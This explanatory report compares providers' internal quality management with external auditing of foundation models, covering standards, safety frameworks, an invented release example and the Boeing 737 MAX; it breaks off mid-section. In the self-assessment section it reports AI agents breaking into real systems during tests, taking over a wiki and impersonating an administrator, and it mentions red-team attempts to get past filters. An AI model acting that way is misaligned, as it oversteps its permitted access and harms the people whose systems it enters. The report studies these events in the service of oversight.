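# Internal quality management and external auditing of foundation models before and after release

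## What is the dispute about?

The companies that build the most capable AI models do most of the safety checking on those models themselves. Their staff choose the tests, run them, judge the results and decide when a model is ready for customers. Policymakers, researchers and the companies disagree about whether careful internal checking is enough, or whether independent outsiders should examine these models before and after release.

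### Foundation models

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term "foundation model" for any model "trained on broad data" that developers can adapt to a wide range of tasks. The term in EU law is "general-purpose AI model". Developers first train the model on an enormous body of material, using a task that needs no human labelling, such as filling in the missing word of a sentence. This stage is called pretraining. They then adapt the model, either by training it further on narrower data (fine-tuning) or by giving it written instructions. A bank's chat assistant, a programming tool and a program that writes up doctors' notes can therefore all run on the same model.

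Many products share a model, a trend that Bommasani and colleagues called homogenisation. They noted in 2021 that nearly all leading language systems already descended from a handful of models, and that a defect in such a model, like an improvement, can reach every product built on it. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) gives the economic reason for the trend, which is that these models consume so many resources that their makers must reuse them to recover the cost. If some odd phrasing gets a model to drop its refusal to help write malware, every product built on that model starts out with the same flaw. The firms selling those products can add filters, but they usually cannot repair the model, and they may not know the flaw exists. The model's behaviour comes from training and not from rules that an engineer wrote down, so nobody can find the flaw by reading the design, and someone has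 to test the model to find it.

People disagree about whether oversight should focus on the foundation model and its developer or on specific uses of the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for focusing "upstream", on the model and the company behind it, because a fix there improves many products. It holds that an audit of a firm that builds on someone else's model is fully credible only if somebody has audited the model too. It still calls for separate checks on high-risk uses. Google took nearly the opposite position during the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. Its *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023) argued that safety depends on the specific use, and that the law should cover these models only within high-risk applications.

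### What the terms mean

Auditing, evaluation, red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses) and assurance are often used as synonyms, but the differences between them matter in this dispute. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Assessing AI* (2025) warns that using them interchangeably may make the terms meaningless.

A provider, usually called a "developer" in American laws, is the company that develops a model and makes it available. Its quality management system (QMS) is the set of documented policies, procedures, responsibilities and records it uses to control how it designs, tests, releases and corrects its product. For example, a QMS might include a rule that no model ships until a named officer has signed off on the test results, along with the signature itself.

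Internal audit is a unit inside the company that reports to the board and is independent of the teams it examines. A safety team might test whether a model can be coaxed into explaining how to make a nerve agent. An internal auditor then checks whether the team ran the tests that the procedures prescribe, whether those tests reflect how the model really behaves, and who can overrule the result. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, sort this work into three levels: the model itself, the systems around it (access controls, logging, protection against theft) and governance (board oversight, release decisions, escalation). A company can hire an outside firm to do all of this work, and the audit still counts as internal because the firm answers to the company's board. Few AI providers seem to have promised internal audits.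 *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found internal audit "almost entirely absent" from the policies in which companies set out which model capabilities trigger which tests and safeguards.

Brundage and colleagues use *evaluation* for any activity that measures or analyses a model, a system or the organisation running it, and *verification* for confirming that a particular claim is true. An audit is a narrower activity in which a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's records, technology and claims to establish whether the claims are accurate or whether the organisation meets a standard. The audit is external if that party is independent of the company. For example, a laboratory that measures how well a model breaks into computer networks is evaluating the model, but the work is an audit only if the laboratory also checks whether the provider has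 complied with a standard, such as its published promise to withhold any model above a given level of hacking skill.

A pre-market audit is an external audit that finishes before the provider releases the model to customers or the public. Post-deployment evaluation covers testing, monitoring and incident review once a model is in use, including use inside the company. The two can overlap in time because a provider's engineers often work with a model well before its release.

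### The possible arrangements

| Arrangement | Who examines | What they examine | What the public must still take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider checks alone | The provider's testers and internal auditors | Potentially everything | The whole result |
| Provider checks with outside review | An independent reviewer | The provider's test results, procedures and records | That the records are complete and the tests were sound |
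| Outside testing of the model | Independent evaluators running their own tests | The model's behaviour, sometimes its internals | That customers get the same model, and that the company's other practices are in order |
| Government testing | A public agency | Usually dangerous capabilities | The findings, where the tests are secret |
| Continuing outside access | Evaluators with standing access, or working inside the company | The live system, its updates and its incidents | Whatever lies beyond the agreed access |

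Outside reviews of a provider's own checks vary in depth. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Anthropic commits to a third-party review about once a year but limits it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer can establish that the company followed its procedure but does not assess whether the procedure controls the risk. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, went further by examining Anthropic's reasoning about danger when it reviewed the company's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first real audits in the field. They grade audits on four AI Assurance Levels, according to how much the auditor accepts from the company without checking.

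Outside evaluators who run their own tests on a model tend to specialise. Gomez and colleagues mention Apollo Research, which looks for scheming and deception, and Irregular, which assesses hacking ability. Brundage and colleagues found in late 2025 that most evaluators had only black-box access, so they could send the model inputs and read its outputs but could not see its internal workings.

The British and US governments test foundation models. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, directs officials to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. It also directs officials to measure the models' hacking abilities through a classified process.

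Proposals for continuing access range from automatic monitoring of a live system to placing outsiders inside the company. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (September 2026) lists such placements as one of several options.

A government or a company can combine internal quality management and external auditing. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) recommended a mix of the two after a public consultation. According to NTIA's *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024), internal assessments supply much of the material that independent evaluators would verify, so a weak internal system leaves them less to check.

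### One model from training to update

Take an invented provider, Marlow, and an invented model, Tern.

Marlow trains Tern from January to April. Its engineers save snapshots of the model and test them for dangerous abilities, as the company's quality management system requires. Internal auditors can check that the tests happened on schedule and that somebody acted on a bad result. An external auditor could do the same only with access to the snapshots and training records, which providers seldom grant.

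In May, Marlow's staff start using Tern to write code, including code for its successor. No customer has used it yet, but an employee could already misuse it, a thief could copy its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), and Tern itself could do damage while working as an agent with access to company systems. Post-deployment evaluation should begin with this internal use. Gomez and colleagues found in December 2025 that external checks largely missed this stage. An audit that aims only to finish before the public release can come after weeks of internal use.

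In June and July, before release, Marlow runs its final tests and drafts a system card, the document that reports a model's tests and safeguards. During this time, an outside reviewer can read the evidence, independent evaluators can attack the model, and a government agency can carry out its 30-day review. A pre-market audit must finish in these two months, before someone at Marlow decides whether to release the model.

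Tern goes on sale in August, and a software firm uses it to build a tool for hospitals. The firm has to check how the tool handles patients' records, but it relies on Marlow for nearly everything about the underlying model.

By October, Marlow has rewritten Tern's standing instructions, loosened a filter after customers complained about refusals, connected the model to a web browser and begun sending easy questions to a smaller, cheaper model. Tern's weights haven't changed since July, but the system customers use now differs from the one that was audited, which is called configuration drift. Brundage and colleagues expect some audit conclusions to become misleading "within days or weeks" for this reason. They propose that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding expire when those conditions change. Under its QMS, Marlow should decide which changes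 require new tests. An outsider can question that decision only if Marlow reports the changes or the outsider can observe them.

In November an agent running on Tern deletes a customer's files. Marlow's incident team investigates, and an outside reviewer with standing access could check both the team's explanation and its repair. By then Tern's successor may be in internal use. Gomez and colleagues estimate from 2024 figures that major releases are about 110 days apart.

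### Who checks, when, and who may stop a release

People who argue about "independent auditing" are often arguing about three things at once, and an answer to one does not settle the others.

The checker might be the provider's own staff, a commercial audit firm, a nonprofit, a university group or a public agency. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) adds standards bodies and the EU's notified bodies, which are organisations that member states designate to assess products. Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to check models under public supervision, because they doubt that most governments can hire enough experts or keep pace with the technology. In the European negotiations of 2023, the Spanish presidency left the choice between internal and external testers partly open. It proposed that "internal or qualified external red teams" test the most powerful models, according to Akin Gump's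 *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023).

The timing of external audits is a separate choice. Someone worried about delay may accept outside monitoring after a model's release but still object to a compulsory wait before it. That monitoring would come too late for people who fear that a model could be too dangerous to release at all.

The dispute is also about who should have the power to block a release. An auditor can report that a model is unsafe but have no power to stop its release. Under the voluntary accord between the White House and six AI companies, the auditors report to a committee of each company's own board, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that either a government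 agency or authorised private bodies could do the testing, while the government would hold the power to block or reverse a release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he describes voluntary reviews up to 30 days before release, which could become formal requirements later. Sam Altman of OpenAI wants an international forum, led by the United States, that certifies companies and countries. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that all three accept outside testing before release but disagree over whether the government alone should make the final decision.

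Actual oversight has been less orderly than any of these plans. The June executive order expressly authorises no licensing or advance permission requirement for new models. Yet by mid-July, according to Axios, the US government had intervened twice to restrict or delay access, first to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then to OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

### The two positions

Those who would leave the checking to providers argue that the provider knows the model best and that product-safety law already lets makers assess their own products, with regulators able to check the assessment. Google set out much of this case in a 2023 paper. It welcomed red-teaming, which it thought could be done internally, but expected that requiring external testing before and after a model goes on the market, regardless of the identified risk, would be unworkable. It argued that testers had no settled standards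 for how much access they needed or how to disclose their findings, and that too few people were qualified. It also warned that an outsider working for several competitors would see each one's secrets, and that publishing a model's weaknesses could help attackers. A newer objection is to government approval more than to auditing itself. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the investor David Sacks had dismissed a regulatory agency as "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences, and had predicted queues of models awaiting approval and a handicap in competing with China.

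Supporters of outside checks point first to the provider's incentives. A company racing to release a model also judges whether that model is too dangerous to release, which Brundage and colleagues say puts pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early. Even an honest team can persuade itself that its doubts are unfounded. Outsiders bring other expertise and can compare companies if they work with several. Supporters also argue that publishing more information would not be enough, because much of the important information is rightly confidential and takes an expert to interpret. In their view, customers, insurers and governments need an independent expert who has seen it, and the examination has to continue after release because the product keeps changing. Brundage and colleagues propose this in addition to internal checks. Amodei would require third-party testing of models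 above a threshold of computing power in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

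## What does a provider's quality management system contain?

Manufacturers were using quality management systems long before foundation models existed, and the parts are easiest to see in a simple product. One of a kettle company's written requirements, for example, might be that the handle stays below 50°C while the water boils. A named engineer is responsible for meeting this requirement. Under the company's design and change controls, nobody may change the handle's plastic without the engineer's approval and a new test. Testers measure a sample from each batch, a manager approves the batch for sale, and each leaves a dated record.

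When a customer later burns her hand, the complaints desk logs her report and the company recalls the batch, which deals with the immediate fault. Corrective action means stopping the fault from recurring. Investigators check the records and find that a supplier changed its plastic without telling anyone, so the company rewrites its contracts to require notice of such changes. Some months later, the executives hold a management review, where they look at complaints, test results and audit findings together and decide what to change in the quality management system.

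Foundation models fit this cycle less neatly because their requirements are harder to test than a handle's temperature, which an engineer can specify and measure with a thermometer. If a developer writes that a model must not help people make malware, much of the difficulty lies in choosing a test for that requirement and a pass mark.

### ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001

The best-known requirements for a quality management system are in ISO 9001, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). According to the American Society for Quality's guide *ISO 9001*, more than a million organisations have applied the standard. It follows a plan-do-check-act cycle, in which a company sets its requirements and responsibilities, carries out the work, checks the results (partly through internal audits) and acts on what it finds. The company largely decides how to do each step. ISO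 (2026) launched a new edition in September, and companies are beginning to switch from the 2015 version.

In December 2023, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001, which applies the same cycle to AI. India has adopted the text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024). The standard's clauses cover leadership, planning, operation, internal audit, management review and corrective action. It mainly adds three tasks that a company must plan and then carry out: assessing the risks of its AI, choosing controls for those risks, and assessing how an AI system could affect people and society. The standard applies to organisations of any size and type and sets no limit on what a model may be able to do, so a firm with a simple photo-sorting tool and a developer of the most capable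 models could both meet it.

Private certification bodies, not ISO itself, audit companies and issue certificates, and accreditation bodies check the certifiers. CEPA, a policy institute focused on US-European relations, reported in 2026 that AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM all held ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. So external auditors have already examined how these companies manage AI, but as CEPA points out, the certificates don't guarantee that ChatGPT's answers are accurate or that nobody can misuse Claude.

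ISO and IAF, the international association of accreditation bodies, made the same distinction for ISO 9001 in a 2009 joint statement, *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001*. They explained that the standard sets requirements for a company's management system, "not for its products". A certificate should give customers confidence that the company can consistently deliver what it promised. It does not mean that every product will be sound, or that the company's products are better than a competitor's.

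A company can also have only part of its work certified. IBM's certificate, for example, covers the management system behind its Granite language models. Anyone relying on a certificate therefore needs to read its scope as well as the company's name.

### Article 17 and the European standard

Article 17 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as hiring tools, to have a quality management system with thirteen elements. The requirement does not apply to foundation models as such. Before sale, the provider needs a strategy for complying with the law, including how it will handle modifications, as well as procedures for design, development and testing, a list of the technical standards it will apply, and systems for managing data and risk. After sale, it needs procedures for monitoring the product, reporting serious incidents and communicating with authorities and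 customers. The remaining elements cover record-keeping, resources and suppliers, and a framework that sets out who is accountable for what.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC drafted a standard, prEN 18286, to turn this list into procedures that a company can follow and an auditor can check. They opened the draft for comment on 30 October 2025. The law firm CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* goes through it clause by clause. The draft differs most from ISO 9001 in its definition of "quality", which is compliance with rules that protect health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas quality in ISO 9001 has more to do with satisfying customers. A hiring tool that unlawfully screens out disabled applicants could satisfy the employers who use it and still fail to meet the draft's definition.

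Under the draft, a provider translates each legal requirement into a verifiable design requirement. Testers then follow a written plan with pass marks and reproducible test conditions. The provider must finish validation, the check that the system is fit for its intended purpose, before putting it on the market. Even a modification that isn't substantial needs validation. If a system keeps learning after sale, the provider can plan certain changes in advance, but it must set acceptance criteria for them and track their cumulative effect.

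Once the system is in use, the provider monitors it against thresholds that trigger corrective action. The provider must normally report a serious incident within fifteen days, or within ten after a death and two when the incident affects critical infrastructure. It can meet the deadline with a provisional report and submit the full one later.

The clauses on suppliers could matter most to developers of foundation models. A provider must evaluate and monitor the firms that supply its components, data and services, and verify what they deliver, on site where necessary. A firm that builds a hiring tool on Tern, the invented model from the previous section, would presumably have to treat Marlow as a supplier. It would then need test results and notices of changes from Marlow, which Marlow could supply only if its own quality management system produced them.

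CEN and CENELEC published the final version of the draft in July as EN 18286:2026, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes as the first standard to support the AI Act. The European Commission then listed it in the EU's Official Journal, and it became applicable on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The listing gives providers that follow the standard a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume they meet the matching parts of the Act but can still ask questions and find otherwise. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not give this presumption. The European standard also calls for evidence about each AI system, while ISO/IEC 42001 mostly concerns the organisation.

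### Safety frameworks as quality control

The written requirements for a foundation model's most severe risks come mainly from the provider's own safety framework. For each dangerous capability, such as giving a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon, the provider sets a threshold and a test, specifies the safeguards required above the threshold, and names the person who signs off on release.

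A model that crosses a capability threshold can still go on sale if its safeguards are good enough, unlike a kettle whose handle gets too hot, which has failed and goes back to the designers. This has already happened. Gomez and colleagues note that models from OpenAI and Anthropic crossed thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which triggered stronger safeguards and security under the companies' frameworks.

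Crossing a threshold also changes what the provider has to prove. Before that, the provider can argue that the model isn't capable of much harm, with a capability test as the main evidence. Once the model has crossed the threshold, the argument depends on the safeguards. Filters miss some harmful requests, attackers find new ways around them, and no filter helps once a thief has copied the model's weights. The provider therefore needs evidence about its security, monitoring and decision-making as well as about the model.

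Companies that have signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must also describe in their frameworks who is responsible for managing the risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) sets out four responsibilities. In a typical company, a board committee would handle risk oversight, and the managers who develop and release the model would own the risks. A central risk or safety team would provide support and monitoring, and the people responsible for risk assurance would check whether the others' work is adequate. The company must also give them all adequate resources, including staff, money and computing power.

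### Internal audit

Internal audit is the established way for a large company to provide that assurance, and Gomez and colleagues wrote their December 2025 paper partly to show how it could work under the Code. They used professional auditing standards, research on risk and the literature on AI governance to list options for four design choices (what to audit, who should do it, how often, and what information the auditors may see), and rated the benefits and drawbacks of each option. They did not test the options in a company, so the ratings are informed judgements.

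Internal auditors check the safety team's work, so they can't also help do it. Gomez and colleagues describe an arrangement in which a chief audit executive draws up an audit plan based on the company's main risks, and the board approves it. The auditors' rewards don't depend on releasing a model. Staffing is a problem because few people understand both auditing and advanced AI. A company may recruit auditors from its safety team, but they then need a cooling-off period before they examine controls they helped design.

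The paper finds that auditing at a single level would not be enough. Auditing the model gives the most direct evidence about danger, but it costs the most, can delay a release and goes out of date fastest. Audits of access controls, logging and incident response stay current longer and can draw on ordinary cybersecurity auditing, but they don't show how dangerous the model is. Governance audits are the cheapest. They consist largely of interviews and document reviews, and the decision-making structures they examine change slowly. But a company can do well in a governance audit while its technical controls are failing. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit-reporting company Equifax, which had risk registers and incident policies in 2017 but left unpatched a known software vulnerability that attackers used to get in.

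The company can staff the internal audit function itself, hire a firm to run it, or keep a chief audit executive and bring in specialists for particular jobs. Gomez and colleagues prefer the last option because the most sensitive material can stay with employees while outsiders add expertise and credibility. They point to METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report, in which METR worked mainly from Anthropic's answers to a detailed list of assumptions and did not inspect most of the underlying evidence. This kept secrets inside the company but made the review's conclusions depend on the accuracy of the answers. Full outsourcing is quick to set up, and the British bank Monzo began that way before moving most of the work in-house, but an AI developer would have to share its most sensitive information with another firm.

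Timing is harder. Companies in most industries audit high-risk areas about once a year, but Gomez and colleagues estimate a pace of releases at which an AI developer could put out three major models between annual audits. They recommend annual audits as a baseline, more frequent ones after an incident or an unexpected jump in capability, and some continuous automated checking. A rapid review of a single issue gives only limited assurance and takes six to eight weeks, about as long as Marlow has between the start of Tern's final tests and its release.

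### One release decision

Suppose that Marlow's board approved the current safety framework in January. Under one of its thresholds, if a model can break into at least 20 of 40 simulated computer networks without human help, Marlow may release it only behind a filter that blocks requests for help with hacking. The filter passes if no more than 5% of a red team's attempts to get past it succeed.

In March a snapshot of Tern breaks into 11 networks. In June the finished model breaks into 23, and the head of safety records that Tern has crossed the threshold. The testers file the score with the exact model version, the tools it could use, the number of tries it had and the full transcripts. These details matter because the same model might have broken into only 15 networks with worse tools or fewer tries.

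Engineers add the filter, and the red team makes 500 attempts to get past it. The filter fails because 31 of them (6.2%) succeed. Blocking those 31 prompts would correct only the immediate fault, so Marlow's engineers look for the cause. They find that 22 of the successful prompts were in languages other than English, while nearly all the filter's training examples were in English. They retrain the filter on more languages and change the procedure so that every later filter gets a multilingual test. The red team then writes 500 new attempts, because the filter might have learned to recognise the old ones. Of the new attempts, 14 (2.8%) succeed.

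The release file goes to Marlow's chief operating officer in late July. It contains the results, the head of safety's recommendation to release and a dissent from a researcher who thinks the 40 networks are too easy. The officer approves the release on condition that customers use Tern only through Marlow's servers and that the filter stays on.

Internal auditors have no vote on the release, but they have been reviewing the process since June. Marlow's procedures require a hacking test before staff begin using a new model. The auditors find that staff began using Tern in May, when the latest test result was from the March snapshot, and Tern had trained for another month after that snapshot. They report this to the board's audit committee because the safety team should not decide whether a criticism of its own work matters.

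| Step | Record | What an outsider could check later |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the threshold | Dated framework and its earlier versions | Whether Marlow set the limit before it saw the scores |
| Testing for hacking ability | Model version, tools, number of tries, transcripts, score | The result itself, by repeating the test, if Marlow kept the model and the simulated networks |
| Testing the filter | All 1,000 attempts and their outcomes | Whether the second 500 were really new, and how the filter copes with the outsider's own attacks |
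| Corrective action | Failure report, cause, revised procedure | Whether the transcripts support the stated cause, and whether later filters got the multilingual test |
| Sign-off | Release file, recommendation, dissent, signature, conditions | Who decided, when, and what evidence they had |
| Internal audit | Finding and the board committee's response | Whether anyone fixed the problem before the next model |
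| Later changes | Change request and decision on retesting | Whether the live system still matches the one Marlow approved |

The two tests are the easiest steps for an outsider to check, because the outsider can rerun them instead of relying on Marlow's scores. The sign-off is harder to check because the file can show that the officer received the researcher's dissent, but not whether he read it or whether someone had told him that the launch date could not move. An outsider can find a test that staff ran but never filed only if the computer logs show the run. Anyone who wants to know whether 20 networks was a sensible limit has to judge the danger independently, because all of Marlow's records are based on that limit.

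In October, customers complain about refusals, and Marlow's product team wants to loosen the filter. Change control should lead to another 500 attempts, because Marlow approved the release based on the earlier result. If the team skips the change request, the release file will describe a filter that customers no longer have. At the management review in January, executives can consider the October change alongside the failed filter test and the auditors' finding, and decide whether the researcher was right that the 40 networks are too easy.

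## Are a provider's own checks enough?

In the Marlow example, the company's own staff found the weak filter, and its internal auditors found that employees had started using Tern too early. Defenders of self-assessment would say that insiders find most safety problems, and they are probably right. Critics mostly accept this, but they worry about the problems that insiders overlook or would rather not find, and about whether outsiders have good reason to believe the results.

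### The case for self-assessment

A provider can test any snapshot of a model at any time, with the safeguards on or off, and can search every transcript it has kept. Anthropic ran a large search of this kind in 2026, after its Claude models had gained access to real companies' systems during hacking tests that should have run offline. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three such incidents. It later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The wider search found nothing as serious beyond the four incidents the company knew of by then.

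Outside evaluators have far less to work with than the provider does. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) could send prompts to the model through Anthropic's servers for ten business days. It based its assessment mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. When an outside assessment depends this much on the provider's data, it is unclear how much it adds to the provider's own checks.

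The break-ins suggest that preparing for outside review can help a provider find what its own checks missed. Anthropic's first scan missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth incident, which dated from January. Employees came across those transcripts in August while assembling material to share with METR, after the company had published its account of the first three incidents. They might have found the fourth without that preparation. However, an outside partner had built all four of the faulty tests, so involving outsiders can also create hazards.

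Qualified outside evaluators are also scarce. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, wrote in August 2025 that few organisations could assess these models rigorously and securely. Even an experienced evaluator can run out of hard enough tests. In June 2026 METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. A law that required an audit of every major release would have to rely on whichever evaluators were available, and a poor audit might give false reassurance.

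Providers have the same difficulty, though. Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have become too easy for its models, according to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The shortage of experts is a good reason to introduce audits gradually, but it doesn't make a provider's unreviewed conclusion more reliable.

Foundation models also lack agreed standards. Google's 2023 paper recommended judging models by their performance and compared this to crash tests, which measure what a car does in a collision, not how the factory built it. American carmakers certify their own cars, but against public federal standards, and both the government and an insurer-funded institute obtain cars and crash them. Without comparable standards, a provider that tests its own model must also devise the test and choose the pass mark. Outsiders also can't buy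 a copy of a model that its maker uses only internally.

Security is a stronger objection, because every organisation that holds sensitive material is another target for thieves. In March 2026 attackers stole a key from METR and used it to run public models at its expense. In May others probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection it had mistakenly exposed. METR (2026) believes that neither group obtained sensitive information, but it considered both near-misses and increased its security spending. The risk depends on what an evaluator holds. One that queries a model through the provider's servers never has the weights, and showing evidence to a few vetted people is much less risky than publishing it.

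Defenders can also point out that companies sometimes act against their own commercial interests. According to X-Risk Daily's newsletter *X-Risk Weekly* (2026), OpenAI said on 7 August 2026 that it had paused parts of the development of its Astra model after internal evaluations found significant progress in programming and hacking. Anthropic's August risk report contains admissions that few critics could have forced the company to make. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists several, including a production training run that trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour and a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap in a filter against misuse for chemical and biological weapons.

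These points favour self-assessment, but outsiders see only what a company decides to announce. The filter gap went unnoticed for most of a year. OpenAI said on 18 August that it would slow its model development, but X-Risk Daily reported that this followed an incident in which one of its agents had broken into another AI company, Hugging Face, during testing. Disclosure can also come late. OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board, at one point impersonating an administrator. According to *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue," But Recent Developments Lead Increasingly-Concerned Researchers* (Moody, 2026), OpenAI seems to have known about this for many months before the public did.

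### What Google and the Frontier Model Forum proposed

In its 2023 paper, Google opposed compulsory external testing and argued that outside access to proprietary systems should remain "a measure of last resort". It proposed that the law require each provider to have an approach to red-teaming and to disclose its methods and procedures rather than its red-team results. The proposal's weakness is that a company can describe a sound method and still carry it out badly.

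Two years later, the Frontier Model Forum was more open to outside assessment. Its report supports third-party assessment "where appropriate" and gives three uses for it: confirming the developer's own tests, examining the model by different methods, and supplying expertise the developer lacks. The forum says, and most supporters of auditing would agree, that such assessments complement internal work and corporate governance but don't replace them. It also says that repeating a developer's tests often reveals subtle but important problems, such as mistakes in the original testing or hidden bias in the scoring methods.

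There is still disagreement over who decides when an assessment is appropriate. In the forum's account, developers bring in assessors at the times and depths "most likely to produce meaningful test signals". A careful developer might use this freedom to direct scarce experts to the models closest to a dangerous threshold. But the developer with the most to hide has the strongest reason to decide that no assessment is needed, and nothing in the forum's approach would stop it from doing so.

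Google's practice has changed since 2023. In 2025 the company signed the EU's Code of Practice, which expects outside evaluation of the riskiest models, with exceptions. It also took part, with Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the danger from AI agents working inside the companies. Demis Hassabis has since proposed outside reviews before release. These steps contrast with the paper's hostility to external testing. But Google's view of compulsory testing may have changed less than its practice, because it was objecting to a legal requirement that would apply whatever the risk, while the Code is voluntary and Hassabis's reviews would begin as voluntary too.

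### Conflicts of interest and blind spots

The first argument against relying on self-assessment is that the people who judge whether a model is ready are under commercial pressure. This can bias their judgment even if they don't lie, because they can interpret an ambiguous score generously.

Independent internal auditors can reduce the pressure, and legal liability and reputation give executives reasons to be careful. But these protections are weakest on borderline calls, because a lenient decision looks the same as an honest one. In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* agreed with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR's doubt shows the difficulty of letting one company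 set a threshold, decide whether its model has crossed it and change it later. It is not evidence of bad faith, and reasonable people could differ on whether the models had crossed the threshold.

Even a team with no conflict of interest can have blind spots. People who build a model together tend to share assumptions about how it will fail, and they also share tools. Anthropic used Claude to search those 9.2 million transcripts for Claude's own misbehaviour. This may be the only practical way to read so many, but a model might overlook behaviour that resembles its own. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it noted some low-severity misbehaviour that the company's alignment assessment had missed.

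Providers also make more ordinary oversights. Anthropic argued in February 2026 that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, based partly on an internal survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) found that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". The sample was also small, and METR thought the survey's framing and coarse answer options made the results weak evidence. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mostly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release. Based on Anthropic's report alone, it would probably have disagreed. A published description of the survey, which is roughly the kind of disclosure Google proposed in 2023, would not have revealed the miscounted answer.

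A company can look for its own blind spots by having employees who did not write a safety case attack it. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) was published with a review by two Anthropic employees and another by METR, an outside reviewer. Outsiders can share a company's blind spots too. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic socially, too short of staff and too dependent on the company's goodwill to be a real check. This argument supports using more and better outside reviewers, but it also counts against assuming that any outsider will do.

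### Claims that nobody else can check

Suppose Marlow has a smaller rival, Petrel. Marlow spends eight weeks testing its new model for hacking ability. Petrel spends one week, uses easier tests and gives the model fewer tries. Each company then reports in its system card that its model falls below the company's threshold. A hospital choosing between them can easily find out which model writes better summaries, but it can't tell whose statement about hacking deserves more trust. Marlow has therefore paid for seven more weeks of testing without gaining an advantage that customers can see.

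This is a version of the problem that the economist George Akerlof described in 1970 for used cars. When buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones, they won't pay extra for a good one, so owners of good cars have less reason to sell. If the same holds for safety testing, careful providers will come under pressure to test less, even if everyone involved would prefer that they didn't.

Reputation might prevent this. If Petrel's model helps someone attack a bank, customers will leave. But reputation works much less well for rare disasters than for frequent, traceable failures, because a company can cut corners for years before a disaster happens. Marlow could also publish its full test results, but that might help attackers and competitors. Hiring an external auditor would let it prove its case without publishing everything.

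That last remedy doesn't need a law, since a careful company can buy an audit to stand out. The case for requiring audits is that much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who never bought it. The bank's depositors had no say in whether the hospital chose Marlow or Petrel. But a compulsory audit would cost a small company a larger share of its revenue than a big one, so a badly designed requirement might protect Marlow from competition more than it protects the public.

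Even after an outside check, the public may be unable to verify a claim. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. Readers still have to take the details on trust, but they have the judgement of people who saw the evidence and don't work for the company.

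### The Boeing 737 MAX

Critics of self-assessment often cite the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a faulty reading from a single sensor activated MCAS, flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control.

US law allows the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to delegate certification work to a manufacturer's employees. Boeing paid and managed the employees who did this work, but they were supposed to represent the FAA while doing it. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that by November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. The arguments for delegation resemble those for self-assessment in AI, since Boeing had far more engineers than the FAA and they knew the aircraft better.

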